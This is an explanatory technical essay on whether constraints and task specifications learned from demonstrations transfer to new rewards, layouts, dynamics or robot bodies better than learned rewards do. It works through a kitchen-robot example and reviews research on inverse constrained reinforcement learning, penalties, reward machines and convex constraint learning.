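# Do learned constraints and task specifications transfer better than learned rewards?

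## What does it mean for a learned constraint or specification to transfer?

In learning from demonstration, a machine learns what to do by watching someone else do it. The simplest methods copy the demonstrator's actions. Others infer something behind the actions, such as a goal or a rule, and the machine then plans its own way to meet it. The main reason to infer goals and rules is that they can be reused. A sequence of arm movements that clears one table will miss the plates on the next, but the rule "dishes go in the sink" holds in most kitchens. An inferred goal or rule *transfers* if it still produces the right behaviour in a target setting that differs from the source setting, where the demonstrations took place.

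A learning algorithm can infer a reward to maximise, a constraint that prohibits certain behaviour, or a specification of the steps in a task. Researchers often claim that constraints and specifications transfer better than rewards. Testing this claim requires agreeing on what changes between the original setting and the new one, and what counts as success.

Suppose a kitchen robot watches people clear a table. They scrape each plate over the bin and then put it in the sink. They also walk around a rug, although the straight line to the sink crosses it.

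### One task in four forms

All the forms build on the same model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, what it holds), a set of actions $A$, a transition law $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later events count for less. Roboticists call the transition law the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions.

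A **scalar reward** $r(s,a)$ gives each state and action one number. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of those numbers,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return. In the kitchen, a reward might pay 10 when a scraped plate lands in the sink, and deduct 1 for every second that passes and 5 for every second on the rug. Because everything goes into one sum, a second on the rug trades against five seconds of delay. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the process backwards: it starts from demonstrations and infers a reward that explains them.

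A **constraint** keeps the rug out of that sum. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, here 1 for each second on the rug and 0 otherwise, and a threshold $\alpha$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \alpha,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected discounted total cost and the reward covers only plates and time. With $\alpha = 0$ the constraint is hard, and the robot may never touch the rug. With $\alpha > 0$ it is soft, and a little rug is acceptable on average. A soft constraint can be looser than it sounds. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it permits even very costly states, provided the chance of reaching them is small enough. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,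 write a hard constraint more directly, as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and enforce it by striking those actions from the robot's options.

Inverse constraint learning infers the constraint from demonstrations, usually with the task reward already known. The evidence is behavior that earns less task reward than an available alternative. The people in the kitchen walked around the rug even though crossing it would have been faster, so something other than the task reward must have kept them off it.

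The order of scraping and sinking raises a separate difficulty. If the robot's state records whether the plate is clean of leftovers, an ordinary reward can pay for "scraped, then sink". If the camera shows only a plate, no function of the present state and action can. A **reward machine** supplies the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite automaton with a starting state, possibly some terminal states, a rule that moves it from state to state according to which propositions are currently true, and a rule that determines the reward in each state. In their running example a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee to an office, but only if it has first picked the coffee up and has broken no decorations on the way. The kitchen task has the same shape:

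| Machine state | What happens | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: plate not yet scraped | *scraped* | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | *sink* or *rug* | end | 0 |
| $u_1$: plate scraped | *sink* | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | *rug* | end | 0 |

The reward now depends on history if the state describes only the kitchen, but it depends only on the present if the state also includes the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also note that any ordinary scalar reward is a reward machine with a single state. Both produce numbers, so they differ in memory and visible structure.

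A **temporal logic formula** does away with the numbers. Linear temporal logic takes true-or-false propositions and joins them with the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus operators for time: always ($\Box$), eventually ($\Diamond$) and until ($\mathcal{U}$). The kitchen task becomes

$$\Box \neg \textit{rug} \;\wedge\; (\neg \textit{sink}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{scraped}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond \textit{sink}.$$

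A specification might require that the robot never be on the rug, that the plate stay out of the sink until the robot has scraped it, and that the plate eventually reach the sink. Each run either satisfies all three requirements or fails. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) define a specification as a set of traces, the sequences of states and actions that count as success. They concede that such a set cannot encode an aim like "run as fast as possible", though a designer can sometimes get the same behaviour from a yes-or-no task such as winning a race.

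Formulas and reward machines are defined over propositions like *rug* and *scraped*, while a robot's sensors deliver pixels and joint angles. A **labelling function** connects them by mapping each state (or each step from one state to the next) to the set of propositions true there. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires that the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that fails in the kitchen if the labels cannot distinguish a scraped plate from a dirty one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats the machine and its labelling function as a pair, a "labeled" reward machine. That pair seems the right unit for thinking about transfer, because even if the formula above is copied unchanged to another kitchen, the robot still needs a labelling function that recognises the rug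 there.

### Where the claim comes from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their argument that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They were comparing the reward with the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls that they wanted rewards for two purposes, to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in some domain. It also recalls that they granted that an agent could learn a policy directly, though they saw the reward as the more economical description.

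Researchers have continued to make that comparison. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) argues that one reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning over imitation is that a reward can be re-optimised in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field's aim as recovering rewards that transfer across dynamics.

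Learned rewards may not transfer because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) observe in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not, in general, guaranteed to transfer to another, even a similar one. Guaranteeing transfer requires extra conditions, such as demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics.

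Advocates of constraints and formulas then applied Ng and Russell's argument against policies to scalar rewards. Scobee and Sastry argued that a simple reward plus a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observed that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing that". The goal is usually easy to write down, and different agents often share the prohibition, as all vehicles share a speed limit. It would therefore make sense to learn the prohibition from one agent and give it to others, and they reported that their learned constraints did transfer to agents with new bodies and new rewards. For formulas, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues called Boolean specifications an "easily transferable formalism". Liu and colleagues are more cautious in their survey, where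 they expect both learned rewards and learned constraints to generalise, but in different ways.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the complaint against scalar rewards with an agent that can take two routes to a goal. The dirty route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The risky route reaches the goal cleanly with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in a bad state forever. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. The dirty route always enters one, so the risky route is right for every $p$ below 1.

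Suppose we try to get this behaviour from a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of $r$ for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The penalty is $r$ for one step in a bad state and $r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 5r$ for staying there forever, so the risky route has an expected penalty of $5pr$. With $p = 0.1$, this is $0.5r$, and any $r$ above 0.16 makes the agent choose the risky route. With $p = 0.3$, it is $1.5r$, so a larger penalty only makes the risky route look worse, and no penalty works. The formula $\neg \textit{bad}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{goal}$ favours the risky route in both cases.

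The reward in this example does fail to transfer when the dynamics change, but Littman and colleagues wrote the formula by hand, so the example shows what a formula can express, not whether a learner would find it. They also explain that the formula has an advantage because translating it adds a bit of memory to the state, which records whether a bad state has occurred yet. With that bit in the state, a scalar reward also works if it is 1 at the goal when the bit is unset and 0 otherwise.

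### Four kinds of change

The claim that a learned constraint or specification transfers is incomplete without a statement of what changed. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle et al., 2023) classifies transfer by whether the robot, the environment or the task differs between source and target, and more than one can differ at once. Its "environment" category includes both the layout of a place and its physics. It is useful to separate the two here because changes in layout and changes in physics challenge a learned rule in different ways.

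| Change | What differs in the model | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| New reward or goal | $r$ | The robot must set the table, or speed matters more than before |
| New layout | Where objects and obstacles are, and so which states carry which labels | Another kitchen, with the rug by the window |
| New dynamics | $P$ | A wet floor, or heavier plates |
| New body | $P$, and often $S$ and $A$ as well | A wheeled base in place of legs, or a shorter arm |

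Constraints seem best suited to transfer when the reward changes, since the constraint was never part of the reward. When the layout changes, transfer depends on what the learner attached the rule to. A cost on rugs can still apply in a new kitchen, provided the labelling function still works, but a cost on certain floor coordinates fits only the old kitchen's layout. New dynamics don't change the wording of "keep off the rug", but they change how a robot must act to comply. On a wet floor, for example, it has to brake earlier. If every action on that floor carries some chance of sliding onto the rug, no policy can satisfy the rule as a hard constraint.

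A new body changes the dynamics too, and it may remove inputs that the learned function needs. A cost function over seven joint angles is undefined for an arm with five. Formulas seem to have an advantage here because *scraped* and *sink* mean the same for any arm, but the labelling function has to handle the differences between bodies, and somebody has to build or train it for the new sensors.

Most real moves combine several of these. Jaquier and colleagues warn that transfer can also be negative, meaning that knowledge from the source makes the robot worse at the target task than it would be without that knowledge. For example, a constraint learned in a cramped kitchen could easily make a robot perform worse in a large one.

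### What a fair test needs

For scalar rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a precise criterion. Take the learned reward $\hat r$, find its best policy $\hat\pi_P$ under new dynamics $P$, and score that policy by the demonstrator's true reward $r^*$. The learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics $\mathcal{P}$ if, leaving aside a regularisation term in their version,

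$$\max_{\pi} J^{P}_{r^*}(\pi) - J^{P}_{r^*}(\hat\pi_P) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

Under this definition, whether a learned object transfers depends on the behaviour it produces in the target, so a learned reward can look nothing like the true one and still transfer.

A constraint needs two scores of this kind, the true return and the true cost. Cost alone is not enough, because a robot that stands still violates nothing. A constraint that forbids safe behaviour is *over-conservative*, which shows up only as lost return. This happened when Anwar and colleagues moved learned constraints from one simulated robot to two others. Both of their baseline methods reached zero violations but earned less than an agent trained without any constraint. Return alone is not enough either, because a robot that breaks the rule by crossing the rug gets the plates in sooner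 and scores higher. To measure both, the experimenter must know the true rule and hide it from the learner, which is easy in simulation but harder in a real kitchen.

The scalar-reward baseline also has to start from the same knowledge as the constraint learner. Inverse constraint learning is normally given the task reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations and fixing the reward makes the problem more tractable (Liu and colleagues). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to recover the whole reward. If the constraint learner then does better in the target setting, the reason may be this extra knowledge, and the form of what it learned may have mattered little. For one baseline, Anwar and colleagues removed this advantage by modifying GAIL, an imitation method that trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's,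 so that it kept the known reward and learned only a correction to it. For formulas and reward machines, equal knowledge means giving the reward learner the same propositions as input features and enough memory to represent the order of events, which in Littman and colleagues' example is a single bit.

Finally, the constraint or specification being tested has to be learned from demonstrations. Toro Icarte and colleagues write their reward machines by hand, and Littman and colleagues do the same with their formula. Results like these show that a correct specification can be useful in more than one environment, but not that a learner will find it. Demonstrations rarely determine which specification is correct. For example, "keep off the rug", "keep out of the middle of the room" and "stay close to the counter" all fit every trip people made in the source kitchen. In a kitchen where the rug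 lies along the counter, a robot that learned to stay close to the counter will walk the length of the rug.

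## Why might a constraint survive a change of reward when a penalty does not?

The kitchen reward deducted 1 for every second of delay and 5 for every second on the rug. Suppose crossing the rug takes two seconds and gets the robot to the sink six seconds sooner. Crossing gains 6 and loses 10, so the robot walks around. Then guests arrive early and the owner triples the penalty for delay. Crossing now gains 18 and still loses 10, so the robot crosses. A robot with a separate constraint to keep off the rug would still walk around.

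Most of the case for constraints under a change of reward rests on this arithmetic, but it doesn't settle how a learner should infer the constraint. The learner can infer a separate cost function, which is a difficult optimisation problem, or a penalty, which is a negative term added to the known reward. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the penalty is easier to learn and no worse in other respects. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agreed that it is easier to learn but argued that it transfers worse.

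### Folding the constraint into the reward

Inverse constraint learning usually solves three problems, one inside another. In the innermost, an agent looks for the policy that does best on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Around it, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and raises it as long as the agent exceeds the constraint's threshold. In the outermost, it adjusts the cost function until the agent can no longer outscore the demonstrator. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy, the whole problem is

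$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi).$$

Hugessen and colleagues noticed that $c$ and $\lambda$ appear here only as a product. If the learner may choose any positive multiple of any cost function it considers, then every $\lambda c$ that the three-level search could reach is already a candidate cost function, and a search over $c$ alone finds the same optimum. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known. A neural network with unbounded output allows this rescaling, but the classifiers in earlier constraint learners do not, because their output lies between 0 and 1.

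They tested the idea on five simulated robots (an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum), most with a limit on the robot's position along one axis. The basic version, IRL-Base, clips the penalty to between 0 and 20. The fuller version, IRL-Plus, replaces the clipping with a term that pushes the penalty towards zero wherever the demonstrator went. It also estimates the value of reward and penalty separately, and periodically resets the last layer of the policy network. They trained each version for five million steps with five random seeds, and measured how much reward the robot collected before its first violation and the share of episodes in which it broke the constraint.

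The main comparison was with an implementation of the constraint learner from Malik, Anwar and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Across all five robots, IRL-Plus collected significantly more reward on each of four summary statistics and broke the constraint significantly less often on three of them. IRL-Base also had significantly fewer violations on three, though its gain in reward was not always significant. The results for individual robots were noisier. At least one version of the penalty learner clearly beat the constraint learner on reward for three robots, and the confidence intervals overlapped for the other two. When Hugessen and colleagues mixed rule-breaking runs into the half-cheetah demonstrations, both methods kept violations near zero, and IRL-Plus collected significantly more reward only with the smallest share of bad runs, 20 per cent.

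The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the constraint learner did badly when Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt it on their own algorithm, so they decline to conclude that the penalty approach is always better. Folding the constraint into the reward seems to have done no harm on these benchmarks. But they ran every test in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, so the results don't measure transfer.

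### A penalty that is just large enough

Yue and colleagues make their objection with two paths. In the source setting, a path through an unsafe state pays 2 and a safe path pays 1. The demonstrator takes the safe one. A penalty learner can explain this with any penalty above 1 on the unsafe state, and in their example it settles on $1 + \beta$ for some positive $\beta$. In the target setting the unsafe path pays $\beta$ more than before and the safe path $\beta$ less. With $\beta = 0.5$:

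| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, reward alone | 2 | 1 | unsafe |
| Source, with a penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | safe |
| Target, reward alone | 2.5 | 0.5 | unsafe |
| Target, with a penalty of 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | unsafe |

A learned hard constraint would simply forbid the unsafe state, and the agent would take the safe path in both settings.

The target requires a penalty above 2, which the source demonstrations could not have revealed. The demonstrator gave up 1 unit of reward to avoid the unsafe state, so we can infer only that the penalty is at least 1.

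A small grid gives the same result with discounting. The goal's reward is 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and the direct route crosses a forbidden square. From the square before it, crossing is worth 4.9 and the detour 2.401. A penalty of 3 lowers the value of crossing to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. Yue and colleagues then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make movement unreliable in four squares. Crossing is now worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour 4.046, so the agent crosses. It would cross even without the unreliable movement, because doubling the reward alone makes the detour worth 4.802, still less than 6.8.

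Their Theorem 5.3 states the general condition. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of an action in the source, with the penalty included, and $Q'(a)$ its value in the target. If $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $a_C$ a forbidden one, the penalty fails when

$$\big[Q'(a_C) - Q(a_C)\big] - \big[Q'(a_E) - Q(a_E)\big] > Q(a_E) - Q(a_C)$$

and the same holds for every other permitted action in place of $a_E$. The right-hand side is the margin by which the demonstrator's action won in the source. In the grid that margin was about 0.5, while the move to the target raised the value of crossing by 4.9 and of the detour by only 1.6. Rearranged, the inequality just states that the forbidden action now scores higher, so the theorem is mostly bookkeeping. Its use is that the shift in value splits into a part due to the new reward, a part due to the new dynamics and a part due to the change in the best policy,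 and any of them can use up the margin.

### What the cost function guarantees, and what it takes to learn

Lemma 5.2 gives a guarantee for hard constraints. Call an action tempting if it would earn more reward than the demonstrator's policy does from the same state. If the demonstrator is doing as well as the constraint allows, a tempting action that the demonstrator never takes must be forbidden, and the learner gives it a positive cost. Let $G$ be the set of state-action pairs that are tempting and forbidden in both the source and the target. By the lemma, any cost function consistent with the demonstrations keeps the agent out of $G$ in the target. This is because a hard constraint allows no cost at all, so a cost of 0.01 rules out an action as firmly as a cost of 100, however much reward the action would earn.

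Separating the tempting actions from the merely unattractive ones takes data. Yue and colleagues compare learners that can query any state and action and observe both the next state and the demonstrator's choice. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the penalty learner needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms and terms that depend on the size of rewards and costs. For the cost learner the power is 6 instead of 4. The ratio is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at their discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 at 0.99. The extra factor comes from estimating how much more or less reward each action would bring than the demonstrator's policy.

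But both figures are upper bounds, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the cost learner needs that many more samples. The better evidence for a difference is that the penalty learner converged sooner in the paper's experiments.

### The experiments mostly change the scale of the reward

The main experiments use four 7×7 gridworlds, in which an agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal in another without entering forbidden squares. In the source settings, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the agent moves randomly 5 per cent of the time. In the target settings, the reward rises to 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four gridworlds, and the rate of random moves doubles to 10 per cent. Both learners found safe policies in the source settings. In the target settings, agents with the transferred penalty entered forbidden squares, while those with the transferred cost function had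 costs near zero and rewards near the demonstrator's.

Because the reward and the dynamics change together, these results can't show which change did the damage. A further test, this time with a soft constraint, isolates the reward. Yue and colleagues took one of the gridworlds, kept its dynamics fixed and raised only what the goal pays:

| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
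|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost function | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

All the reward in these gridworlds is at the goal, so raising it multiplies the whole reward by some factor $k$. An agent that maximises $kr$ minus a penalty $p$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $r$ minus $p/k$. Multiplying the reward by 1.6 therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 1.6 in the source setting. So the learned penalty was between 1.4 and 1.6 times as strong as the source setting required. There is no reason to expect a larger margin from a learner that stops adjusting the penalty once its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

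Apart from the extra randomness, these targets are therefore the same tasks in different units. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes neither the best policy nor the best policy under a constraint. If the owner knows that the reward has gone up sevenfold, multiplying the penalty by seven restores the original trade-off. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, points out that a penalty's weight has meaning only relative to the objective beside it. The weight therefore rarely carries over to another problem, whereas a constraint's threshold is in the constraint's own units. The paper is about requirements that engineers specify by hand, but the reasoning applies to learned ones too.

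The problem is harder when the new reward is for something else, such as a new goal or a different balance between speed and care, because no single scaling factor corrects the penalty. The two-path example changes the reward in this way, but none of the experiments do.

The half-cheetah test has the most realistic robot here, but it too mostly changes the scale of the reward. The simulated robot is not allowed to go behind a certain point on its track. In the target, Yue and colleagues multiply all rewards by 1.1 and add slight noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the robot's observations. Over three random seeds, the transferred penalty failed to prevent violations and the transferred cost function did better. If a 10 per cent rise in reward is enough to undo a penalty, the penalty was barely sufficient before. But the cause is uncertain. The penalty came from IRL-Base, the weaker of the two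 methods in Hugessen and colleagues' paper. As they describe it, IRL-Base also rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. If that step was still active in the target, it would have cancelled the factor of 1.1, and the failure would need another explanation, perhaps the noise.

### Would a larger penalty do?

In the two-path example, a penalty of 1.5 fails but 3 works in both settings, so the obvious remedy is to make the penalty very large.

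Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that this works for hard constraints in a deterministic system. They start from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. Some states outside it are already doomed, because every course of action from them ends in failure. Assume that failure follows within $T$ steps of becoming doomed. Then there is a finite penalty $p^*$ such that, for every larger one, the best policy for the penalised reward is also safe and the best policy under the hard constraint. For discrete time steps they give

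$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{D}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_D$ is the highest reward available in a doomed state, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leads to or stays among the doomed states, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that keeps the system safe. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe policy achieves from any state that is not doomed. The bracket is the most an agent could gain by acting unsafely minus the least it could gain by acting safely. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ offsets the discounting of a failure $T$ steps away.

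In practice, the last factor greatly affects how large the penalty must be. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.7, and the worst case for every term, a penalty of about 2.4 is enough if failure is immediate ($T = 0$). The required penalty rises to about 166 if there are ten steps between the point of no return and the failure, and to nearly 6,000 if there are twenty.

In theory, a penalty larger than $p^*$ does no harm. So an engineer who can bound every reward the robot will ever receive, and who knows the dynamics well enough to bound $T$, can choose one penalty that works for all of those rewards. That penalty transfers as well as a hard constraint does.

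In the hard-constraint case, a good part of the constraint's advantage comes from prior information. The constraint learner is given a threshold of zero, which means that no gain in reward can justify a violation. The penalty learner isn't given this information, and it fits a penalty just large enough to explain the demonstrations. A fairer test would give both learners the same information, for example by multiplying the learned penalty by a thousand.

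Demonstrations also can't show that a rule is hard. Someone who gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid a state might refuse to enter it for any reward, or might enter it for 1.6. In the target of the two-path example, the unsafe path yields 2 more units of reward than the safe one. If the demonstrator would enter the unsafe state for anything above 1.5, then the penalty learner is right to take the unsafe path, and the constraint learner gives up reward for nothing. Yue and colleagues score both learners against a rule they assume is hard, which decides the question in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a rule about a robot arm near a person's face, but probably not for one about a rug.

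Massiani and colleagues note that large penalties can also make an agent explore poorly and leave the numerical problem badly conditioned, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Many current algorithms, including the one Hugessen and colleagues used, also reward the agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this extra reward, no finite penalty reproduces a hard constraint exactly. A large enough penalty comes as close as desired, though, and above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action is the same as under the constraint. The 2021 theorem also assumes that some policy avoids failure with certainty. In Littman and colleagues' example of the dirty and the risky route, neither route did, and raising the penalty made matters worse.

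### Soft constraints need a new multiplier each time

With a soft constraint, even a well-chosen penalty can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Massiani and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay put for no reward or take a risk that earns a reward of 1 and ends in failure. The constraint allows it to take the risk one time in ten. Below a penalty of 10, the best policy always takes the risk, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two scores the same, so maximising the penalised reward does not determine how often the agent takes the risk.

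Rewarding randomness removes this knife edge, because each penalty then produces one definite mixture of actions. But the right penalty still depends on the reward. In an example from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), two actions are worth 0 and 2, and the agent may choose the better one at most three quarters of the time. Without the constraint, an agent with the paper's randomness bonus would choose it with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88 per cent. To bring that down to 75 per cent, a penalty must reduce the difference in reward from 2 to $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so it has to be 0.9. If the better action is worth 4 instead, the old penalty leaves a difference of 3.1, and the agent chooses that action 96 per cent of the time. Meeting the constraint then takes a penalty of 2.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour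 warn that a reward that incorporates the constraint need not generalise to new dynamics or new constraints, and this example shows that it need not generalise to new rewards either.

A constrained agent avoids the problem because it finds a new multiplier for each reward. Hugessen and colleagues anticipated this, pointing out that their learned function equals the one a constraint learner would find, up to a constant factor. An engineer can therefore remove it from the reward, use it as a cost function in the new task and let the algorithm find a new multiplier. On this basis they claim "no loss in the transferability of the constraint". Yue and colleagues instead test the penalty reused at its old size.

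So the two groups disagree less than it seems. The failures that Yue and colleagues report come from how they reuse the learned function, and may have little to do with how a learner finds it. Neither group ran the experiment that would settle this, which is to learn a penalty with the method that takes less computation, reuse it as a constraint, and compare it with a cost function learned with the method that takes more. The reused penalty might not work perfectly. Yue and colleagues allow a correction to the reward to be positive or negative, and a bonus on the safe path explains the two-path demonstrations as well as a penalty on the unsafe one, but a bonus can't be read as a prohibition. Hugessen and colleagues push their function to be positive partly for this reason. The new task also needs a threshold. Zero is the natural choice for a hard rule, but a neural network rarely outputs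 exactly zero, so small stray costs could forbid nearly everything.

A learned cost function can also fail when the constraint is soft. Yue and colleagues construct a case in which the threshold is 0.8, the true cost of crossing a square is 1 and the learned cost is 0.85 (leaving aside a discount factor common to all three). In the source, the agent stays off the square because 0.85 is over the threshold. In the target, the move onto the square succeeds only nine times in ten, so the learned expected cost falls to 0.765, which is under the threshold, while the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over it. The cost function has the same weakness as the penalty, because the demonstrations show only that the cost is above 0.8, not how far above.

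A new reward can also threaten a transferred soft constraint, although the summary on Yue and colleagues' poster lists new dynamics as the only threat. Their appendix shows that a change in the best policy shifts the expected cost of an action, and a new reward usually changes the best policy. Their guarantee for soft constraints requires the dynamics to stay the same and the source's best policies to remain best in the target. Strictly, then, the theory covers a change of reward under a soft constraint only if the change doesn't affect what the agent should do.

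### Rules that the demonstrator had no reason to break

Even for hard constraints, Lemma 5.2 covers only the set $G$, the violations that were tempting in both settings. If a forbidden action was never worth taking, the demonstrations can't show that it is forbidden. Suppose the kitchen has a second rug under the window, and nobody needs anything near the window. People stay off the rug, but they would do so even without a rule about rugs. If the owner later asks the robot to water the plants on the windowsill, the shortest route crosses the second rug, and a constraint learned square by square would not forbid that route.

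This limit matters most when the goal changes, which is the kind of change constraints are supposed to handle best. A new goal makes different shortcuts attractive, and the more they differ from the old ones, the less the demonstrations will have revealed about which of them the true rule forbids. Multiplying a reward by seven leaves the same shortcuts attractive, so the experiments above favoured the cost function in this respect. Demonstrations of several different tasks in the same kitchen would reveal more of the rule, because each task tempts people to take different shortcuts.

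## What happens when constraints learned on some tasks are used on others?

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning), a method that learns from demonstrators who all obey the same constraints. For example, an observer in a shared kitchen can assume that everyone follows the same house rules, even without knowing what each person is trying to do. CoCoRL doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards or the dynamics.

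### Averages of safe behaviour are safe

CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by a few totals. The experimenter picks features of behaviour, such as seconds on the rug and seconds beside the hot stove, and the learner adds up each feature over a run, with the usual discounting. Write $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ for the expected totals under a policy $\pi$. Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost function is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$ and an unknown threshold $\alpha_j$. Constraint $j$ then becomes

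$$\phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \alpha_j.$$

Suppose one person's trips average 0 seconds on the rug and 4 beside the stove, while another's average 2 and 1. A robot that flips a coin before each trip and copies one of them will average 1 and 2.5. Whatever the weights are, its cost is halfway between theirs, so if both people are within the threshold, the robot is too. The same holds for any other mixture, because for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

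$$\phi_j \cdot \big[\lambda\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big] = \lambda\, \phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi_2) \le \alpha_j.$$

In this sense the set of safe policies is convex. With many demonstrators, the mixtures fill the convex hull of their totals, the smallest convex shape containing every demonstrator's point. Each flat side of the hull defines a linear inequality on the totals, so it can serve as a cost function with a threshold. CoCoRL passes these constraints to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximises the new reward while staying inside the hull.

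Every policy inside the hull is safe as long as the demonstrators were safe, even if they were bad at their tasks. A policy may slightly exceed a threshold when the learner has to estimate the totals from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, since for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. This makes the method cautious. A robot that averages 0 seconds on the rug and 1 beside the stove falls outside the hull of the two people above, although it spends no longer than either of them in either place. The demonstrations don't establish that time beside the stove is bad, since they also fit a rule that requires a minimum amount of it.

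Staying inside the hull can also reduce the reward the robot earns. If the demonstrators are optimal or nearly so, and the new reward comes from the same distribution as theirs, this loss shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrators grows. On a new kind of task, whose reward comes from outside that distribution, the robot will still be safe but may earn much less than the true constraint allows.

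### Why a shared penalty may not exist

Lindner and colleagues give two arguments against using inverse reinforcement learning here. The first is that for some constrained problems, every reward function that explains the demonstrations also makes some unsafe policy optimal. For example, a robot might be able to leave the kitchen by two doors but be allowed to use each at most half of the time, so it must use them equally often. A reward function that makes this optimal must give both doors the same reward, because otherwise always using the door with the higher reward would be best. But if the rewards are equal, always using the left door is also optimal, and it breaks the rule. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one may have only random ones.

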